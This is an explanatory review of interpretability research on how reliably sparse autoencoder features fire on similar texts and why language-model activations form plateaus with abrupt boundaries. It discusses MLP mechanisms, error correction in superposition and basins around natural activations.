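Researchers usually work out what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature represents by reading texts on which it is active. If all of them mention watermelons, it looks like a watermelon feature. But those texts don't show how often the feature is inactive on other texts about watermelons. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) therefore measured feature sensitivity, which they define as how often a feature is active on new texts similar to those that activate it. The term is confusing here because a feature with high sensitivity in this sense tends to stay active when the wording changes.

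In one test of a feature's reliability, a language model is given 15 short texts on which the feature was active and asked to write 10 similar ones. The feature's score is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. The prompt doesn't describe the feature, because an inaccurate description could make a good feature look unreliable.

One study sampled 10,000 features from the roughly one million in a sparse autoencoder trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Only 2,061 had enough examples and stayed active when those examples were shortened. Most of these scored well. But of 1,347 features that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts that imitated their known examples, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitation does not seem to explain these failures. Human raters, who did not know where each text came from, judged 79% of the texts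 that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its known examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it.

Average feature sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000. The test excluded more features from the larger SAEs, so the comparison covers only a minority of their features.

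Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested features with paraphrases instead of newly written examples. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 that keep only the k highest-scoring features for each input. Rare features, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, were the least stable. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the share of rare features that survived a paraphrase from 65% to 50%, while quadrupling the total number of features had almost no effect. Features active on at least half of all inputs nearly always survived, partly because the measure would give a perfect score to any feature that is always active.

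The proposed cause is the cutoff, which keeps only the k highest-scoring features. Suppose k is 3 and the four highest scores are 5, 4, 2.01 and 2.00. If a paraphrase lowers the third score by 0.02, the fourth feature replaces the third, although the activations have hardly changed. Consistent with this, 94% of active features in the group closest to the cutoff disappeared after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the group furthest above it.

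The effect of k is harder to interpret. Tian and colleagues found that SAEs with more active features had higher average sensitivity, the reverse of Huang and colleagues' result. The two studies used different models, amounts of training and test texts, so it is unclear why they disagree. Part of the decline that Huang and colleagues found may also come from comparing different kinds of feature. In their largest SAE, the average feature can be active on at most 0.26% of inputs when k is 32 and 1.04% when k is 128, so their "rare" features are unusually common in the first case and ordinary in the second.

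Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that small adversarial edits to a text can greatly change which sparse autoencoder features are active. When they instead replaced one word with a synonym, only 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed the same. They also tracked the strongest and weakest features for each text, and none of these switched on or off. This fits the idea that most of the turnover is among features near the cutoff. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports larger changes in the set of active features when a prompt gained extra context or a surrounding instruction than when it was edited locally.

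An unstable sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature is weak evidence that the model's own representation is unstable, because the SAE's cutoff turns the feature on or off. The abrupt shifts that occur when one input is blended into another, by contrast, are in the model's own activations. Comparing the features' scores before the cutoff, along with the distance between the original activations, would show whether the change is in the model's representation or in the SAE's output.

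## Why do a language model's activations shift abruptly when one input is blended into another?

Researchers blend two prompts by mixing the activations they produce in a language model, since no text lies halfway between them. As the mix shifts gradually from one prompt to the other, the activations in later layers often barely change at first, then change sharply over a short stretch, and then barely change again. Researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus. Plateaus develop during training, and in the best-studied case the feed-forward parts of the network produce most of the effect. It is less clear why training leads to plateaus. Recent tests give some support to the hypothesis that they arise because the model corrects small errors caused by superposition.

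### Blending two prompts

The usual procedure starts with two prompts that differ only in their last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". Their activations therefore match at every position except the last. Researchers record the last token's residual stream early in the model, a₀ for one prompt and b₀ for the other, and mix the two:

a₀ + α(b₀ − a₀), with α going from 0 to 1.

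For each α, they put the mixed vector in place of the original and run the remaining layers. Let x be the resulting activations at a later layer, and let A and B be the activations there for the two unmodified prompts. They then plot

d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖),

which starts at 0 and ends at 1. If the later layers were linear, x would move along the straight line from A to B, and d would equal α. A plateau shows up as a flat stretch of the curve, and the boundary between two plateaus as a steep rise. Because d is a ratio, it does not show whether x has moved far away from both A and B.

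The comparing unit from the beginning, tanh(10(x₁ − x₂)), also gives a curve of this shape. As the difference between its inputs rises from −0.5 to 0.5, d is 0.02 after 30% of the path and 0.98 after 70%. Since a single saturating unit can produce a plateau, a step-shaped curve alone is not evidence of a complex mechanism.

This procedure changes activations inside the model rather than the input text, and measures how later layers respond. There may be no prompt that would produce the vectors in the middle of the blend. In a linear blend, these vectors also tend to be shorter than those at the ends, so some studies rotate one vector towards the other instead.

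### Plateaus around real activations

In an early experiment on GPT-2 small, reported in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took the activations of ten-token texts after the first layer and rotated the last token's vector in random directions without changing its length. For real activations, the model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. For random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions started to change immediately. A 40-degree rotation moves a vector by 68% of its length, so the plateaus around real activations extend well beyond small changes.

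Heimersheim and Mendel mainly measured the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the rotation, which makes plateaus look flatter than they are. The divergence has its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so for small changes it grows with the square of the change. A perturbation a quarter as large gives a sixteenth of the divergence, even if the activations respond in proportion. This does not explain the difference between real and random starting points, because they used the same measure for both. But plateaus are not completely flat, since later activations moved in proportion to very small perturbations in the experiments by Jaca and colleagues described earlier.

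Heimersheim and Mendel also found that moving a real activation towards another real activation changed the predictions sooner than moving it towards a random vector. If real activations differ in only a few features, this would suggest that the model is especially sensitive to features. However, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. Each direction was the target minus the original activation, so moving along it also removed part of the original.

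Lee and Heimersheim replaced these directions with the difference between two unrelated activations and tested them on about 2 million tokens, in the middle of GPT-2 small. Directions built from real activations then had almost the same effect as directions built from random vectors with matching covariance. Heimersheim later added a note to the original report saying he was less confident in its result about directions. The correction doesn't undermine the finding that plateaus exist, and several of Lee and Heimersheim's curves began with one.

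In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested whether a plausible mixture of features is enough to produce a plateau. They built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, matching the strength and rarity of the features in a real activation. In one version they also matched the angles between each feature and the strongest one. Both kinds of artificial activation had less pronounced plateaus than real ones, although matching the angles made the plateaus more pronounced. Either real activations have structure that this method leaves out, or the SAE's features are not quite the ones the model uses.

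### Training and scale make the boundaries sharper

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studied OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers blended the activations of 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts after the first layer and measured the resulting activations after the last layer. In models with random weights, the median curve of output change against blend proportion was close to a straight line. The curve steepened during training and was steeper in larger models. The untrained models contain the same nonlinear functions, attention and normalisation as the trained ones, so the architecture alone does not produce the plateaus.

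A steeper median curve could mean that more pairs of prompts lie on separate plateaus, or that the boundaries between plateaus are sharper. To tell these apart, the researchers mapped two-dimensional slices of activation space through three real activations. Early in training, the later activations changed smoothly across the slice. Distinct regions then formed, their boundaries sharpened, and a few regions seemed to split, so both changes may contribute to the steeper curve.

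Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning. In the smallest Qwen2 model, three pairs of dissimilar prompts gave a clear step, while three pairs of similar prompts gave nearly straight lines. One of the similar pairs ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". However, the model also predicted different next words for the dissimilar prompts, such as "quiet" after "was very" and "a" after "was in". The regions may therefore correspond more closely to the next word than to the meaning. An analysis of more prompt pairs supported the link with similarity, but the contrast was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models.

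A blend usually crossed only one boundary, but hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer's feed-forward part changed sign between its two ends. Plateaus are therefore probably much larger than the linear regions described earlier, or than their nearest equivalent in models without ReLUs. The researchers saw similar plateaus in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

### The feed-forward parts produce the plateaus

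In October 2025, researchers traced how plateaus form in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They blended two prompts early in the model and recorded d after every later layer. Each layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them steeper. Blending at a later layer left fewer layers to sharpen the curve and gave a smoother step. Over the same number of layers, early layers sharpened the curve somewhat more than late ones.

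Each layer needs to contribute only a little to the abrupt shift. Suppose each layer moves a point at fraction t of the way between two activations to the fraction 3t² − 2t³. This map leaves the ends and the midpoint in place and pulls every other point slightly towards the nearer end. A point 30% of the way along moves to 22% after one layer, 12% after two, 4% after three and 0.5% after four. At the midpoint, each layer multiplies the slope by 1.5, so four layers make it about five times as steep.

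To find out which part of a layer is responsible, the researchers froze either the attention outputs or the feed-forward (MLP) outputs at their average over the whole blend. Freezing attention had little effect on the curve, but freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, also attribute the effect mainly to feed-forward layers, partly on the basis of their own observations. Attention's small role may partly reflect the procedure, which changes only the last token's activations, so attention still reads the same vectors at every earlier position. Attention could matter more if a blend covered several tokens.

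Normalisation is another possible cause, since it magnifies changes more when activation vectors are short, as they tend to be near the boundary. The researchers repeated the test on a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, the model's normalisation step, and got almost identical curves. However, this version started as an ordinary GPT-2 Large and was trained further after LayerNorm was removed, so its MLPs may have learned to do what LayerNorm had done.

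The Frobenius norm of each MLP's Jacobian peaked at the plateau boundary, much as a classifier's sensitivity peaks near its decision boundaries. More units also switched between positive and negative outputs there, even after allowing for the larger steps between successive activations. The peaks were narrower in deeper layers, as expected, because earlier layers had already pulled most of the blended vectors towards one end or the other, leaving few in the sensitive zone. These measurements show how the boundary forms but don't explain why training puts it there.

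### The error-correction hypothesis

The theory of computation in superposition offers a possible reason for the abrupt shifts. A network computes in superposition if it uses overlapping features to calculate new ones, rather than only storing the overlapping features. Interference between these features disturbs the values that the network reads and computes with. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, put the typical disturbance at about √(k/D) when k features are active in D dimensions and the feature directions are random.

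With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the typical disturbance is 0.16. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and the network counts a reading above 0.5 as a 1. An inactive feature then rarely gives a false reading, because the disturbance would have to be 3.2 times its typical size. But among 100,000 inactive features, about 70 give false readings.

Errors can also build up from layer to layer. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed networks that compute, for every pair of features, whether both are present. Each unit checks whether at least two features in a random subset are active, and the network tests a pair by averaging the units whose subsets contain it. This takes far fewer units than giving each pair its own. But when many such layers are stacked, the errors may grow exponentially. An error of 0.01 that triples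 at every layer reaches 0.81 after four layers, which is enough to turn a 0 into a 1. The researchers therefore inserted a correction layer after every computing layer and proved that this keeps the error small even in very deep networks.

A simple correction applies the following function to each reading r:

2 · ReLU(r − 0.25) − 2 · ReLU(r − 0.75).

A two-unit correction function returns 0 for any reading of a feature up to 0.25 and 1 for any reading from 0.75. This removes small errors, and it means that blending the feature from absent to present gives a plateau, a steep rise and another plateau. A network in superposition has too few units to give every feature two of its own, so the correction layers in the proof share units between features.

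This hypothesis could explain why random perturbations have so little effect on real activations. In 4,096 dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically changes a given feature's reading by only 0.016. Even among 100,000 features, the largest change is about 0.07, so a random step must be about 14 times as long as a step along a feature's own direction to change any reading by the same amount. Even these small changes could affect a random starting vector, because many of its readings may already be close to a threshold.

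Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus in GPT-2 only "weak evidence" for error correction. They prove that correction layers are enough to keep errors under control in the networks they designed, but not that every network that computes in superposition needs such layers. They also assume that features are either present or absent and are rarely active, and real features may not meet either condition.

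### Does the model respond more to one feature than to a mixture of two?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested a more specific prediction. If the model suppresses small changes in each feature separately, a perturbation along one feature should break the plateau sooner than an equally long perturbation split between two features, since each half may stay below its threshold. They describe the response of later layers to a perturbation v as

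R(v) = F(Σ wᵢ |fᵢ · v|^p),

where the fᵢ are directions of length 1, wᵢ sets the sensitivity to each, and F turns the sum into a response. The exponent p measures how much it matters that the perturbation is concentrated in one direction.

Take two perpendicular directions with the same weight w. A step of length s along one of them makes the sum ws^p. If the step is split evenly, its projection on each direction is s/√2, and the sum is 2w(s/√2)^p. For the two sums to be equal, the mixed step must be longer by a factor of

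2^(1/2 − 1/p).

At p = 2 the factor is 1, so a mixture works as well as a single direction. As p grows, the factor approaches √2, and each direction has an independent threshold.

The linear approximation also gives an exponent of 2, because it makes the squared change in later activations equal to vᵀJᵀJv. The approximation always holds for small enough perturbations, so a higher exponent can only appear with larger ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that a formula with p = 2 has at most as many special directions as the residual stream has dimensions. These directions therefore cannot include all the features of a model in superposition.

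The main experiment rotated activations after an early layer of Gemma-2-9B and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. Rotating removes the part of each direction that lies along the original activation, which avoids the flaw in the earlier comparison. A plateau counted as broken when the median response over 30 short texts reached half the largest response along whichever of the two directions had the smaller maximum. The experiment then varied the mixture of the two directions and fitted p to the angles at which the plateau broke.

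The candidate features were of three kinds. Contrastive directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". SAE directions come from the most active features of a sparse autoencoder. MELBO directions come from a search for directions with a large effect on later layers. The controls were random directions, average differences between unrelated activations, and the directions along which activations vary most (PCA). The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula above to each mean.

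| Directions | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Differences between unrelated activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

The effect is consistent but small. If each contrastive direction breaks the plateau at 20 degrees, an even mixture breaks it at about 21.3 degrees. The contrastive result held in six models from different families, and mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when the researchers changed the layers, threshold, type of text or measure of response. When they rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

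The MELBO result is weaker evidence than the other two because its confidence interval almost reaches 2, and because a search for directions with a large effect tends to find directions whose mixtures have less effect.

A value of p above 2 can also arise without any special sensitivity to features. Suppose that the later layers are linear, and that two equally effective directions cause changes there with a cosine similarity of −0.11. The changes partly cancel, so an even mixture has to go 6% further than either direction alone to break the plateau, as it would at p = 2.42. If one direction were reversed, the changes would reinforce each other, and the mixture would break the plateau about 5% sooner. The experiment mixed the directions only with positive weights, so repeating it with one direction reversed would help test this explanation. Cancellation should be no more common than reinforcement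 among unrelated directions, though, so it probably does not explain why the median p was above 2 for all three kinds of candidate feature.

The researchers checked their method on a small network that removes noise from its input and whose features are known. The exponent p was 3 to 3.4 for the true features but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them, so imperfect candidates could make the exponent in language models look lower than it is. But each unit in this network cubes the output of a tanh, which by itself shrinks a small input such as 0.1 to about 0.001. The test confirms that the exponent can detect error correction, but it provides little evidence about whether language models contain any.

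Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with a high exponent p, hoping to find a model's features without labelled examples. In preliminary experiments, the search instead found directions with a high p that did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that a high p seems to be necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

### Barriers between natural activations

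In October 2026, Finlayson and colleagues examined the shape of the plateaus, which they call basins, in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved an activation x around a circle centred on the origin,

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ),

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1 and u is a perpendicular direction, also of length 1. They passed every point of the circle through several layers and measured how fast the result moved as θ changed. Low speed means that the layers squeeze nearby activations together, and high speed means that they spread them apart. For some of the tests they removed the rest of the text and left only the token that marks its beginning, to isolate the feed-forward layers.

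On circles through two natural activations, the speed was low near each activation and rose to a peak in between, which the researchers call a velocity barrier. They also tried synthetic activations, which they either drew from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of natural ones or made by shuffling each coordinate among natural activations. Synthetic activations also lay in a low-speed region, but there was generally no barrier between them. Barrier height separated natural from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model and the type of synthetic activation.

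The barriers must therefore depend on finer structure than the mean and covariance of the activations, such as clusters or combinations of a few strong features. The barriers appeared only after several layers. Across a single layer, the speed profiles of natural and synthetic activations did not differ significantly, which fits the gradual sharpening in GPT-2 Large.

Finlayson and colleagues describe the basins as attracting, based on the length of the activations. Natural activations usually grow moderately as they pass through a layer, while synthetic ones shrink at many layers. After further layers, the synthetic activations begin to grow at nearly the natural rate, as if they had moved into a region the model normally uses. This is indirect evidence that the model pulls unusual activations towards natural ones, because two vectors can grow at the same rate without being close to each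 other. Low speed shows only that the layers compress a region relative to its surroundings.

The basins also seem to affect what the model writes. In Llama, activations from English, Chinese and Greek texts fell into three separate basins, the largest of which was English. The researchers steered the model from English to Chinese by adding a fixed direction to its activations. With a single tuned strength for all inputs, the most likely next token was Chinese for 74.8% of 10,000 tokens of web text. This rose to 77.9% when they chose the strength for each input so that the steered activation landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. On Wikipedia text, which they had also used to tune the fixed strength, the share rose only from 68.1% to 69.1%.

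They take this as evidence that basins play an active role in the computation. The improvement is real, but any sensible way of adapting the strength to each input might help. Comparing this method with another adaptive rule, such as moving each activation a set fraction of the way to the average Chinese activation, would show whether the basins are responsible.

### Other explanations

Heimersheim and Mendel warned that the explanation could be trivial: a model may behave strangely on activations it never encounters. Training may also make a model robust around the activations it does encounter, for reasons unrelated to superposition. For example, GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero and so teaches the model to tolerate noise. But plateaus also appear in Llama models, which do not use dropout in this way, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

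A more serious alternative is that the shifts come from the need to predict a definite next word. A model that has to choose between "quiet" and "a" may learn a sharp boundary between them, as a classifier does between two classes, whether or not its features overlap. The straight curve between "mist" and "dust" fits this explanation well, since a mechanism that corrects each feature separately might be expected to produce a step between those two different words too. But the need to predict the next word does not by itself explain why a mixture of two features has to go further than either one alone.

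Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim raise another possibility, that natural activations lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and that the model moves stray activations back towards it. This would be error correction without fixed feature directions. It would explain the contrast between natural and synthetic activations at least as well as superposition does, because a Gaussian sample has the right covariance but need not lie near a curved surface.

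In some models, layers also correct one another in a different sense, by partly undoing what the previous layer added. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the two contributions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the contributions are equally long, this means that the second removes a fifth of the first. Like the plateaus, this pattern is absent at the start of training and develops during pretraining. But GPT-2 and Phi have plateaus without this pattern, so it can't be necessary for plateaus, though it may contribute to them in other models.

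The strongest evidence for a link between the plateaus and superposition would come from models with known features. Researchers could train small transformers on the same task, some with a dimension for every feature and others with far fewer, and then blend activations from two inputs within each model. If the plateaus were just as pronounced in the models with enough dimensions, correcting interference could not be the main cause.
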